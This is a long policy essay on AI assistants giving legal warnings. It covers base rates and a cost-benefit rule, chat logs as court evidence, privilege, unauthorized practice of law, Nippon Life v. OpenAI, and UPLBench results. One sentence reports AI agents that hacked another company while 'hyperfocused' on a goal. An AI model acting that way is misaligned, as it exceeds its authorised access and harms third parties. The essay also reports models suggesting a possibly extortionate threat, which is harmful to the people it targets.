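Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 1,000 unlawful requests, only about 5 per cent of the warnings would be correct. Reducing false flags helps far more. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of lawful requests, there would be 999 false alarms and about 47 per cent of the warnings would be correct. A lawful user who makes 1,000 requests a year would then get about one unneeded warning instead of about twenty.

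The detector is also more useful where unlawful requests are more common. Suppose that 1 in 20 requests to a voice-cloning tool is unlawful. If the original detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of lawful requests, about 70 per cent of its flags would be correct. A provider could therefore find the same detector useful in a cloning tool but a nuisance in a general assistant.

These figures are invented, but real systems face the same problem. Google's message about CSAM appeared for an average of 20 million searches a month, and Umbach and colleagues note that some of these searches came from people following the news. Ofcom's rule against showing warnings for innocent-looking terms is one way to reduce such errors.

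People also rarely find out whether a legal notice was right. If the niece plays her clip despite a warning, nothing happens, because playing it is lawful. If her cousin posts his despite a warning, probably nothing happens either, because his uncle is unlikely to sue. Both warnings would look to them like false alarms, so even a perfectly accurate detector could lose users' trust where enforcement is rare.

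### When is a notice worth giving?

The share of correct warnings doesn't settle whether a provider should give them. A smoke alarm that usually goes off because of burnt toast can still be worth having. The provider has to weigh the harm that a notice might prevent against its cost to lawful users. A simple rule is to warn when

p × e × H > (1 − p) × c

Here p is the probability that the act is unlawful, and e is how much the notice reduces the chance that an unlawful act happens. H is the harm such an act would cause, including any legal trouble for the user, and c is the burden of the notice on a lawful user. The left side is the expected benefit of the notice, and the right side is its expected burden.

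Here are two requests, again with invented figures. In the first, a detector flags a cloned voice that confesses to stealing from a business. Most such clips are jokes or drama, so p is only 0.04, about the same as in the example above. But publishing a fake confession as real could easily do $50,000 of damage. In the second, someone wants a song's lyrics on a party invitation. This is much more likely to break the law, by infringing copyright, but the harm is perhaps $5. In both cases, the notice reduces the chance of the unlawful act by 10 percentage points and costs a lawful user 50 cents' worth of time and worry.

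| | Fake confession | Song lyrics |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is unlawful (p) | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Effect of the notice (e) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Harm avoided (H) | $50,000 | $5 |
| Cost to a lawful user (c) | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Expected benefit | $200 | $0.15 |
| Expected cost | $0.48 | $0.35 |

The provider should warn about the fake confession but not the lyrics, even though 24 out of 25 confession warnings go to people doing nothing unlawful. A warning about a fake confession is worthwhile if as few as 1 in 10,000 requests are unlawful, while a warning about lyrics is worthwhile only if the request is more likely than not to be unlawful.

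This rule counts harm, so it can advise against a warning when an offence is likely but does little harm, even though many people would warn whenever an act is probably illegal. It also gives providers a reason to resist the defensive habits that Proposition 65 encouraged, since protecting the provider doesn't count in favour of warning.

### Where the rule runs into trouble

Nobody knows these inputs well. The best evidence on e comes from the Australian pornography-site trials, but the effect on someone with a definite plan could be much smaller. It could even be negative if users react like the men who said they would pirate more after a threatening message.

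This uncertainty matters little in extreme cases. The notice about the fake confession would be worth giving even if the estimate of harm were 400 times too high. But the uncertainty matters a great deal in cases between the extremes. If the harm were $200 instead of $50,000, the expected benefit would be 80 cents, and the notice would still be worth giving. If the notice were also half as effective as estimated, the benefit would be only 40 cents, too little to justify it.

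The inputs also aren't independent. The fraudster has a high p but an e close to zero, while the cousin, who doesn't know the law, has a lower p and a much higher e. If the harm is the same, a notice is more justified for a request with p = 0.1 and e = 0.2 than for one with p = 0.9 and e = 0.01.

Habituation is a more serious difficulty, because the rule treats each notice separately. Unneeded notices do more harm as users see more of them, partly by making later notices less effective. In a study by Vance and colleagues, students saw about 70 warnings in three weeks, and when the design of the warnings stayed the same, their rejection of risky apps fell by more than a third. Suppose that 70 notices about song lyrics and similar trivial matters, with a combined expected benefit of $10.50, weaken a user's response to legal notices by the same proportion. If that user then asks for a fake confession,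 the expected benefit of the warning drops from $200 to about $126. The loss of about $74 is roughly seven times the benefit of the trivial notices, before counting anyone's time.

Most users will never request a fake confession, so the average loss is much smaller than this. Still, the calculation suggests that a provider should limit the total number of legal notices a user sees, rather than judging each one as if it were the first. The provider should drop trivial notices first, since they cause most of the loss of attention and prevent the least harm.

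The rule also assumes that a notice always makes a lawful user worse off, but some lawful users want to know what the law allows. If the tenant and her landlord both live in Tennessee, a note that she may generally record their call answers a question she might have been too nervous to ask. In her case c is negative, and the note is worth giving even though she was never going to break the law. Telling her instead that "recording calls may be illegal" would deter her from collecting the evidence she needs.

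## Can a legal warning harm the person who receives it?

A legal warning can harm the user in two ways. Some laws punish people only if they knew they were breaking the law, or punish them more heavily if they did, and a warning saved in a chat log can help prove that they knew. A warning can also frighten people out of doing something lawful, such as seeking medical care. For most offences, though, not knowing the law is no defence, so the warning adds little to the user's legal risk and gives them a chance to avoid it.

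### When knowing the law matters to guilt

People who knew what they were doing can usually be convicted of a crime even if they didn't know it was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court called this rule "deeply rooted in the American legal system" in *Cheek v. United States* (1991). If the tenant secretly records a call that California's law protects, never having heard of that law is no defense. Prosecutors wouldn't need a warning in her chat log to convict her, though it might make them or a judge less lenient.

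Knowing a fact is different from knowing the law. For example, Tennessee's voice law requires proof that the cousin knew his uncle had not agreed, and a note explaining the law doesn't prove that. But if the model asks whether the uncle has agreed and the cousin types "no, he'd hate it", his answer proves that he knew.

For some offences the prosecution must also prove that the defendant knew the law. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns after 1979. He had attended seminars run by a group that thought the tax system unconstitutional, and he said he sincerely believed that wages were not income. He was charged with tax crimes that require "willfulness", which the U.S. Supreme Court defined as the voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty. The Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of the tax code, even an unreasonable one, rules out willfulness.

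The Court added that a jury may consider any admissible evidence that Cheek knew his duty, including the instructions on tax forms and court decisions that rejected his view. A model's statement that wages are taxable would presumably count too. The trial evidence already included a similar warning from a lawyer, who had told Cheek in 1980 or 1981 that courts considered his argument about wages frivolous. A second jury convicted him.

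Justice Blackmun, in dissent, feared that the ruling would encourage taxpayers to cling to frivolous views of the law. The ruling does give people some reason to stay ignorant, but American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. If a user tells a model "don't mention the law, I'd rather not know," that request may be stronger evidence against him than the warning would have been.

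### One T-shirt, with and without a warning

US copyright law offers the clearest example of how a warning can harm the person who receives it. Suppose a woman asks an image tool to put a photographer's picture of a heron on a T-shirt, and then sells the shirts without permission. The photographer registered the picture in time to claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss. The tool might make the design without comment, or it might first write, "This photograph is probably under copyright, and selling copies without a licence would infringe it," to which she replies, "fine, go ahead".

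| | No warning in the log | Warning in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Has she infringed? | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary award | $750 to $30,000 | $750 to $30,000 |
| Reduced award | As low as $200, if she proves she had no reason to think she was infringing | Very hard to obtain |
| Increased award | Up to $150,000, if other evidence proves willfulness | Up to $150,000, and the log helps to prove willfulness |

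The warning could greatly change how much she owes, though not whether she is liable. The warning matters less if other evidence shows what she knew. For example, if the copy she used carried a proper copyright notice, a court would give no weight to a defense of innocent infringement anyway.

Her reply, "Fine, go ahead," also matters because it suggests that she understood the warning and didn't care. If she had instead asked whether her design was transformative enough to be fair use, and the model had said that it might be, the log would help show that she honestly believed she was acting lawfully.

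The form of a notice affects how well it shows that the user saw and understood it. A static notice behind a link is very weak evidence, because few users open it. A triggered warning that the user has to dismiss is better evidence that she saw it. A note in the answer that she then discusses is better still, because her own words show what she understood.

### What courts have done with chat logs

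Chat logs have been cited in a small but growing number of court cases. A Washington Post review, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), found 12 in two years. The number of investigations involving logs is probably much higher, because police don't have to present everything they collect. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Police can also read chats on a suspect's phone. A lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the newspaper that most people consent to a search, although they can generally insist on a warrant.

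In most of the reported cases, the user's messages were more damaging than the model's replies. Above the Law's *Arrested Man Learns ChatGPT Isn't His Lawyer So Much As It's Evidence* (2025) describes a Missouri student who, according to police, told ChatGPT that he had smashed cars and asked whether he could go to jail. The chat began about ten minutes after the vandalism allegedly ended. A legal warning would have come too late to prevent the damage to the cars, and the apparent confession was what interested the police.

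The prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom federal prosecutors accused of starting the blaze that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, comes closer to using a model's statement about the law. According to Axios' *Palisades arson suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to create images of burning city* (2025), he asked ChatGPT during his emergency calls whether someone is at fault for a fire caused by their cigarettes. It answered "Yes" and explained why. According to the criminal complaint, quoted by Fortune (2025), the question suggested that he "wanted to preserve evidence" of a more innocent explanation. Prosecutors could have made the same argument if ChatGPT had answered "No".

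Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that jurors heard from prosecutors how Rinderknecht cursed at ChatGPT when it told him the pictures he wanted were too violent. That was a content warning, but swearing at a legal warning could look just as bad.

The first jury split 10–2 in the defence's favour, and one juror said that the ChatGPT logs proved nothing (Thubron, 2026, *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs to try to link him*). A second jury convicted Jonathan Rinderknecht in November (LAist, 2026, *After mistrial, jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire*). Jurors cited his testimony as key evidence (Eastman, 2026, *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*).

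In a Delaware contract case, a user ignored an accurate warning from ChatGPT. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought a studio and agreed to pay its former owners up to $250 million more if sales went well. Krafton's chief executive wanted to avoid paying this "earnout". According to the Delaware court's March 2026 opinion in *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, ChatGPT told him that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He then followed most of a strategy that ChatGPT drafted for him, dismissed the studio's leaders, and lost in court.

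He had deleted the conversation, but the court had the message in which he told a colleague what ChatGPT had said. The warning probably did him little extra harm. The same colleague had already warned him in writing that dismissing the leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit, and a company can breach a contract without knowing it. If he had listened to either warning, he might have avoided the case.

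Chat logs can also be disclosed in cases where the user isn't a party. In December, a California judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT conversations in lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

### No privilege for talking to a model

Someone who asks a lawyer whether a past act was illegal can usually keep the conversation secret because of attorney-client privilege, but they may not have that protection if they ask a chatbot.

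Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them.

The judge's main reason was that Claude is not a lawyer, which he said was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, including government authorities. Finally, he found that Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice. He considered this a closer question, but noted that Claude disclaims giving such advice. When the government asked, Claude had replied that it was not a lawyer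 and recommended consulting one.

A disclaimer meant to protect users therefore counted against a user's claim of privilege. It probably didn't change the result, since the first reason was enough by itself. But providers should know that "I'm not a lawyer" can have legal consequences for the person reading it.

Heppner also argued for protection under the work product doctrine, which covers materials prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude and the documents did not reflect their strategy. He suggested that privilege might apply if a lawyer directed a client to use the tool. Other courts may be more willing to protect such material. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where the court protected work product prepared with AI.

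More than a dozen large US law firms have since advised clients about this risk, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers should alert clients that AI prompts can be used in court*. A model could give similar advice when a user starts to describe a crime he has already committed: "This conversation may not be confidential in court. Speak to a lawyer before you write down what happened." The model has to give this warning before the user confesses, and it would help him more than a list of penalties.

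### Relying on a model that said yes

A user may also break the law because a model assured him that his plan was legal. Ignorance of the law is no defence, and that usually holds even when someone else caused the mistake.

American law makes a narrow exception for official statements. The Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, excuses someone who reasonably relies on an official interpretation of a law from the body responsible for enforcing it. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned a protester's conviction for demonstrating near a courthouse because the police had in effect told the demonstrators they could stand there.

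Mistaken legal advice from a private source is not a defense to a criminal charge, and even official advice may not be. In *Hopkins v. State* (1949), a Maryland court upheld the conviction of a minister for putting up signs advertising marriages, although a local prosecutor had told him the signs were legal. A defendant who relied only on a chatbot's answer would have a weaker defense than the minister did.

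New York's MyCity chatbot is a harder case because it belonged to the city government. A landlord who followed its wrong answer about housing vouchers could argue that he relied on the city. He would still have to show that a chatbot's answer counts as an official interpretation and that it was reasonable to trust it. The city had warned users that the chatbot could make mistakes, which would count against him.

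German law is more lenient in principle, because section 17 of the Criminal Code excuses someone who could not have avoided a mistake about whether the act was unlawful. But a defendant who asked a general-purpose chatbot when he could have asked a lawyer would struggle to show that his mistake was unavoidable.

An assurance is more useful to a defendant when the prosecution must prove willfulness. Under *Cheek*, a taxpayer who sincerely believed a model's claim that his income was not taxable could be acquitted even if that belief was unreasonable. The chat log would be his best evidence, but a jury may doubt his sincerity if the log shows that he asked six times and believed only the answer he liked.

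### Lawful acts that people give up

A chilling effect occurs when fear of legal trouble stops people from doing something lawful. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for one in *Chilling Effects* (2016), a study of traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. After Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 revealed how widely the US government was monitoring the internet, views of the articles suddenly fell by roughly a fifth, although reading them was legal. If people had lost interest in terrorism for other reasons, the fall would probably have been more gradual.

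Penney's *Internet Surveillance, Regulation, and Chilling Effects Online* (2017) surveyed more than 1,200 American adults about how they would react to several hypothetical situations. Government surveillance and a legal notice addressed to the respondent personally had the greatest chilling effects, and younger people and women were more likely to be deterred. Respondents were only predicting their own behaviour, and a notice accusing someone of infringement is more alarming than a sentence from an assistant. Still, the results suggest that personal notices discourage more lawful activity than general ones do, which is a drawback of the tailoring that makes a model's notes useful.

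The harm depends on what the warning leads people to give up. The niece loses a birthday joke, but a woman who wants information about abortion pills could lose time she can't get back. A warning that "abortion is a crime in your state" could make her think she would be prosecuted for seeking care, though American abortion bans have generally targeted providers rather than patients. She may also have good reason to be careful about what she writes. In 2022, police in Nebraska obtained Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills, and courts later sentenced both to time in custody.

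When a request involves illegal drugs, saying nothing about the law can be as dangerous as giving a frightening warning. Someone whose friend has overdosed may not call an ambulance for fear of arrest. Nearly every US state gives callers some protection from drug charges, and a model that tells the user this may save a life. If the model mentions only the penalty for possession, the user may decide not to call. A legal notice should include the protections that apply to the user as well as the prohibitions.

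Security researchers look for flaws in software so that its makers can fix them. A model might warn a researcher that accessing a computer without authorisation is a federal crime. The warning is accurate, but in 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits or state charges. A useful warning would mention the policy and its limits, and suggest getting the owner's permission or testing one's own equipment.

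Vague warnings pose a similar problem for protesters. Someone planning a march learns almost nothing from "Unlawful assembly is a crime," and the warning may keep her at home. She needs to know whether her route requires a permit and what to do if the police order the crowd to leave.

### Laws that violate human rights

Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes sex between men with up to life imprisonment or, in some cases, death. The UN Human Rights Committee decided in 1994, in *Toonen v. Australia*, that a ban on consensual sex between men violated the right to privacy. Suppose a man in Kampala asks an assistant how to meet other men.

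Suppose a man in Uganda asks an assistant how to meet other men. If the assistant suggests dating apps without mentioning the law, he could be arrested for following its advice. If it refuses because his request is illegal, it treats an abusive law as a good reason not to help him, and he may turn to a less careful source. A better reply would describe the law as a danger: "Ugandan law punishes sex between men with up to life in prison, and police may search phones or pose as dates." It could then suggest ways to stay safer.

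The model can also say that the law violates human rights, but it mustn't imply that this will protect him. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar point in *Cheek*, a much milder case, when it held that a taxpayer's belief that a tax law is invalid is irrelevant to willfulness, even if his argument has substance. The Ninth Circuit's *Willfully Defined*, a model jury instruction for tax cases, likewise states that disagreeing with a law is not the same as misunderstanding it. A court in Kampala is unlikely to be more sympathetic to a defendant who relies on a chatbot's statements about international law.

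The conversation log may be the greatest danger to this user. A warning that begins "As a gay man in Uganda, you could be arrested" records what the police would want to know. The model can give the same information about Ugandan law without describing him. It should also tell him early that other people may be able to read the conversation, and mention any setting that keeps it out of his saved history.

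### Would silence be kinder?

If a warning can be used as evidence against the user, a provider might think it kinder to say nothing, so that the user can later truthfully claim not to have known the request was illegal. For a few kinds of offence, this argument is stronger than it looks.

The T-shirt seller example can be worked through with invented figures. Suppose 1 in 100 such sellers is sued, and courts award $3,000 if the seller wasn't warned and $15,000 if the seller was. Without warnings, each seller's expected cost is $30. With warnings, those who stop pay nothing, and those who carry on have an expected cost of $150. If a quarter stop, the average is $112.50, nearly four times the average without warnings. Warnings would reduce the average only if more than 80 per cent of sellers stopped.

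By contrast, a warning lowers the tenant's expected cost. If she records a call that California law protects, the landlord can sue her for at least $5,000, whether or not anybody warned her. With the same 1-in-100 chance of a lawsuit, the expected cost is $50 without a warning. If a quarter of tenants heed a warning, the average falls to $37.50. Most offences are more like hers, because knowing the law doesn't increase the penalty much.

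Even for the T-shirts, the average doesn't account for each seller's ability to choose. A seller who is warned can eliminate her legal risk by using her own photograph or buying a licence. Without the warning, she still bears the $30 risk, but she can't decide whether the shirts are worth it because she doesn't know the risk exists. A provider that knows about the risk and doesn't tell her has made that decision for her and ignored the photographer, who would rather she stopped.

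Silence also protects users less than it seems to. The Missouri student, Rinderknecht and Krafton's chief executive all left evidence in their own words, which would have existed even if the model had never mentioned the law. Withholding a warning helps only a user who would break the law even if warned, under a rule that depends on what he knew, and who leaves no other sign that he knew it. To protect that user, the provider would also have to withhold the warning from the cousin, even though a single sentence might have kept the cousin out of court.

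## Is telling users the law the practice of law, and who answers for errors?

In most of the United States, anyone may tell people what the law says, but only a licensed lawyer may tell a particular person how it applies to her. A provider can therefore safely display a general legal notice, but a note that answers the user's own question may be unauthorized practice of law (UPL). In October 2026, a closely watched lawsuit over whether a chatbot's maker can commit UPL was still undecided. Providers can also face claims for misstating the law and, much less plausibly, for failing to warn users. A vague notice shown to everyone carries the least risk on all three counts.

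### Information on one side, advice on the other

The states define the unauthorised practice of law (UPL) broadly. Under a court decision that Nippon Life (2026) quotes in a complaint against OpenAI, practising law in Illinois includes "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law. Read literally, that might cover a neighbour who explains a parking ticket. In practice, the line follows the distinction American court staff make between legal information and legal advice. Escher and colleagues explain that it generally makes no difference whether the advice comes from a person, a book or a chatbot.

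*Legal advice vs. legal information*, a guide from the National Center for State Courts, describes advice as strategy for getting the best outcome. The notices below are all written for the tenant who wants to record her landlord. No court has ruled on them, but the distinction between advice and information suggests how to classify each one.

| Notice | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Recording a call without consent is a crime in some states." | Information | It is the same for every reader |
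| "Tennessee lets one person on a call record it." | Information | It states a rule without applying it |
| "If you are both in Tennessee, state law lets you record him." | Unclear | It applies the rule, but only if she supplies a fact |
| "You may record this call." | Advice | It settles her own case |
| "Don't record him. Get his promise by email." | Advice | It recommends a strategy |

The last row poses a problem for anyone who wants models to be both careful and useful. The tenant can safely ask for an email wherever she and her landlord are, but a model that suggests this is making a recommendation about her own dispute. The first notice is the safest for the provider but tells her almost nothing.

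English law restricts much less legal work. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people, including appearing in court, conducting litigation and preparing certain property documents. General legal advice isn't one of them, so an unqualified person in London may tell a tenant that she can record a call. Immigration advice has its own licensing rules, and nobody may pose as a solicitor. But England shows that a legal system can protect the public without reserving every application of law to facts for lawyers.

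### Quicken Family Lawyer

American courts faced a similar question long before chatbots. In the 1990s, Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write their own wills and other legal documents and included video guidance from a Harvard law professor. Texas's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee sued, and in January 1999 a federal district court held that selling the program was practising law and banned its sale in the state.

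A Dallas appeals court held in 1992 that a non-lawyer's manual on wills was the unauthorized practice of law, according to the House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), an analysis for Texas legislators. New York's highest court had decided the opposite in 1967 about Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate!*, because a book for the general public involves no relationship with a particular client. A chatbot is hard to classify as either a publication or a personal adviser, because its maker offers it to the general public but it answers each person individually.

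Within months, the Texas legislature amended the law so that software is not the practice of law if it states clearly and conspicuously that it is "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney". The Fifth Circuit then set aside the ban in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999).

The arguments made in 1999 closely resemble today's. Supporters of the change said that lawyers were expensive and that there were no documented consumer complaints about self-help materials. Opponents worried about "cyber lawyers", interactive videos that would ask users about their problems and give legal opinions. They added that people harmed by bad software, unlike clients of bad lawyers, could not turn to the courts or the State Bar. Other critics pointed out that a product could include the required disclaimer and still claim on the box to replace an attorney.

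That last criticism applies to chatbots. A disclaimer under the text box might satisfy the Texas statute even if the model confidently gives the tenant the wrong state's law. But the exemption covers making and selling software, and a court might regard live personal answers as a service. The National Law Review also warns that regulators elsewhere could treat an AI legal service as unauthorized practice no matter what its disclaimer says.

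### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024 and gave up her right to pursue it. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she could not. Nippon says she then uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). According to Nippon, ChatGPT answered that he had, and she dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write her court papers.

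Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago in March 2026. It says a woman filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in an earlier case with ChatGPT's help, and then started a new lawsuit, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Nippon also wants an injunction to stop ChatGPT from giving legal advice to individuals, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*.

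OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. In a filing quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. It also said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so.

The first argument isn't very convincing, because Nippon is suing the company, not the chatbot. In a discussion reported by Thomson Reuters, one speaker said that AI cannot engage in the unauthorized practice of law because it is not a person, and another replied that the corporation behind it is legally a person. The argument that Dela Torre did the filing herself is stronger. Still, Kalish thinks a friend who gave her the same help would clearly have broken the law, because the exemption for people who represent themselves covers nobody else.

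The result may depend on which statute Nippon chose. A 1917 Illinois law specifically forbids corporations to provide legal services, but Nippon relied on an older one written for unlicensed individuals. If OpenAI wins because the older statute doesn't apply, the case won't settle whether a company can practise law through a chatbot.

Nippon's other claims, for interference with the settlement and abuse of the courts, raise the question of intent. OpenAI says that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot knowingly induce anyone to break an agreement. Nippon replied that OpenAI, after its own agents hacked another company, described them as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

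The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it in October. Nippon's complaint concerns dozens of court papers, so a win would not necessarily make it unlawful for an AI model to tell a user about the law on recording calls. But the injunction Nippon wants is much broader and could cover "You may record this call."

### Terms of use and new bills

Nippon says that OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to forbid people from using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice. It also says that nothing in the terms had forbidden this before, which is too strong, because OpenAI's earlier policies already had a similar rule for businesses that built products on its models. OpenAI says that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

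These terms restrict the user, but they don't stop the model from answering. They could help a plaintiff, who might argue that OpenAI knew its product was giving the kind of advice its terms forbid. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy similarly requires businesses to have a qualified professional review legal advice they give consumers with Claude's help, but a tenant who uses the ordinary Claude app gets no such review.

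Few states have updated their UPL rules to deal with chatbots. California bars AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice, but that law doesn't cover lawyers. When Nippon sued, New York's legislature was considering a bill, S7263, that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue. Under the bill, a company could not escape liability merely by telling users they were talking to a machine. In Texas, by contrast, a disclaimer is all a software company needs.

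### What UPLBench measured

Escher and colleagues built a test called UPLBench to measure how often models do work that courts reserve for lawyers. They collected 65 cases on the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) from 33 state and federal courts, covering immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They turned each case into a conversation in which a user describes a legal problem and makes three requests for the kind of help that got the original non-lawyer into trouble. In one case, a company had drafted a court document for an Ohio couple facing foreclosure. In the conversation based on that case, the user asks which documents to file, asks the chatbot to write them, and then asks what other authorities to cite.

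The researchers ran each conversation six times on each of 23 models, three times with the user's state and three times without it, which produced 26,910 replies. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, checked each reply against instructions based on the court's reasoning. It counted a reply as the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) if any part qualified under those instructions, even if the reply included a disclaimer.

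By this measure, 58.4 per cent of the replies were UPL. The rate ranged from 20.3 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 88.5 per cent for DeepSeek R1, and newer models had significantly higher rates. The rate for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, was 35.6 percentage points higher than for Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic replaced guidance from 2023 that told its models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice. The new guidance says Claude can be like a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. This change may well have contributed to the increase, but the two models also differ in other ways.

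The evidence that models now refer fewer users to lawyers is weaker. Consulting a lawyer or another outside source of help was mentioned in 81.0 per cent of replies and firmly recommended in 61.5 per cent. Newer models did so less often, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The change within conversations was much clearer, with referrals becoming less common between the first and second replies in 22 of the 23 models and a median drop of 12.6 percentage points. Chat-latest, which OpenAI released almost a year after changing its terms, had the lowest rate, 38.8 per cent.

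Four attorneys each read ten of the conversations, 120 replies in all. They found that the models often accepted the user's view of the problem. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 suggested strategies such as bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney would first have asked about the family's finances and whether a delay would help. Llama 4 Scout proposed threatening an insurer with a complaint to the regulator, which one attorney said might count as extortion. The immigration attorney objected when a chatbot asked whether the user had overstayed a visa, because the answer would not be protected the way a client's answer to a lawyer is.

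### How much UPLBench proves

The 58.4 per cent figure doesn't mean that most answers to everyday legal questions break the law. The researchers wrote every request to elicit conduct that a court had ruled on, and they applied rules for human non-lawyers that courts may not apply to software. They also accessed the commercial models through a programming interface rather than the apps most people use.

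The automatic classification is a smaller problem for the overall figure. On a standard scale of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, two of the researchers scored 0.78 with each other, and the classifier scored about 0.6 with each of them. In a pilot, the classifier agreed with a human expert on 85 per cent of replies. If it was wrong equally often in both directions, the true overall rate would be about 62 per cent, close to the published one. The figures for single models are less reliable. Under the same assumption, Llama 3.3's rate would fall from 20 to about 8 per cent and DeepSeek R1's would rise above 100 per cent, which is impossible, so the classifier's errors must vary from model to model.

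The attorneys' criticisms are informative, but four people reading ten conversations each can't show how common the faults are. The attorneys could also see the researchers' labels while they read. Some of the worst advice, such as a recommendation to submit documents that don't exist, came from a small DeepSeek model released in 2023.

The study's most serious gap is that it didn't compare people who used a chatbot with people who had no help. Advice that a specialist finds inadequate may still be better than guessing, or worse if it gives someone the confidence to file a hopeless motion. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which is more common. They cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI get worse results, but people with weaker cases may be more likely to end up without a lawyer.

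### Should the rules be relaxed?

The case for relaxing UPL rules rests on how few people can get a lawyer. At least one party has no lawyer in three-quarters of state court cases, according to Thomson Reuters. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found that people on low incomes don't get the help they need for 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. Thomson Reuters wrongly applies that figure to all Americans with a legal problem, but the shortage is severe even without that error.

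Software already fills part of the gap. LawHelp Interactive, a free service, has produced more than a million tailored sets of documents in each of the last several years, according to Lauritsen and Westermann's *In With the Old* (2025). They note that zealous defenders of the lawyers' monopoly think such programs already come close to giving advice. NCSC's *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) argues that the patchwork of state rules holds back useful AI tools. Thomson Reuters has published a proposal to limit unauthorized-practice rules to people who represent others in court and to regulate legal software through consumer protection instead.

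Markovich (2025), in *Scaling Justice*, argues that existing consumer and product liability laws already give people strong protection. The Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", gives this some support. The commission made the company pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence, and it didn't need to prove the unauthorized practice of law. But the commission acted years after the advertising began, and the case did little for anyone who had already lost a lawsuit.

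Defenders of the UPL rules reply that clients of a licensed lawyer get legal protections as well as expertise. They can sue the lawyer for malpractice, and the lawyer must keep their secrets and put their interests first. A chatbot's user has none of these protections, and a missed deadline in a deportation case may be impossible to repair. But Escher and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers file more UPL complaints than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few cases of serious harm a year. This suggests that the rules also protect lawyers from competition.

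The case for relaxing the rules is strong for short legal notices. Hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to answer a question about one phone call, so without the model's note the tenant would probably get no help. The case is much weaker for immigration forms and court filings, where someone can lose her home or her right to stay in the country because of a mistake.

### Liability for a missing warning

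Suppose an assistant tells the tenant how to record a call with the landlord but doesn't mention California's recording law, and the landlord then wins $5,000 from the tenant. Under American product law, a manufacturer can be liable for omitting a reasonable warning about a foreseeable danger, a claim known as failure to warn.

She would probably lose. Product liability mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and she has lost only money. Courts presume that people know the law, and they are reluctant to let someone pass on the cost of her own unlawful act. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's words are a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to readers who relied on its guide and ate poisonous mushrooms. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI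 proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed.

European users wouldn't have much more recourse. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury and damage to property or data, but not fines or lost lawsuits.

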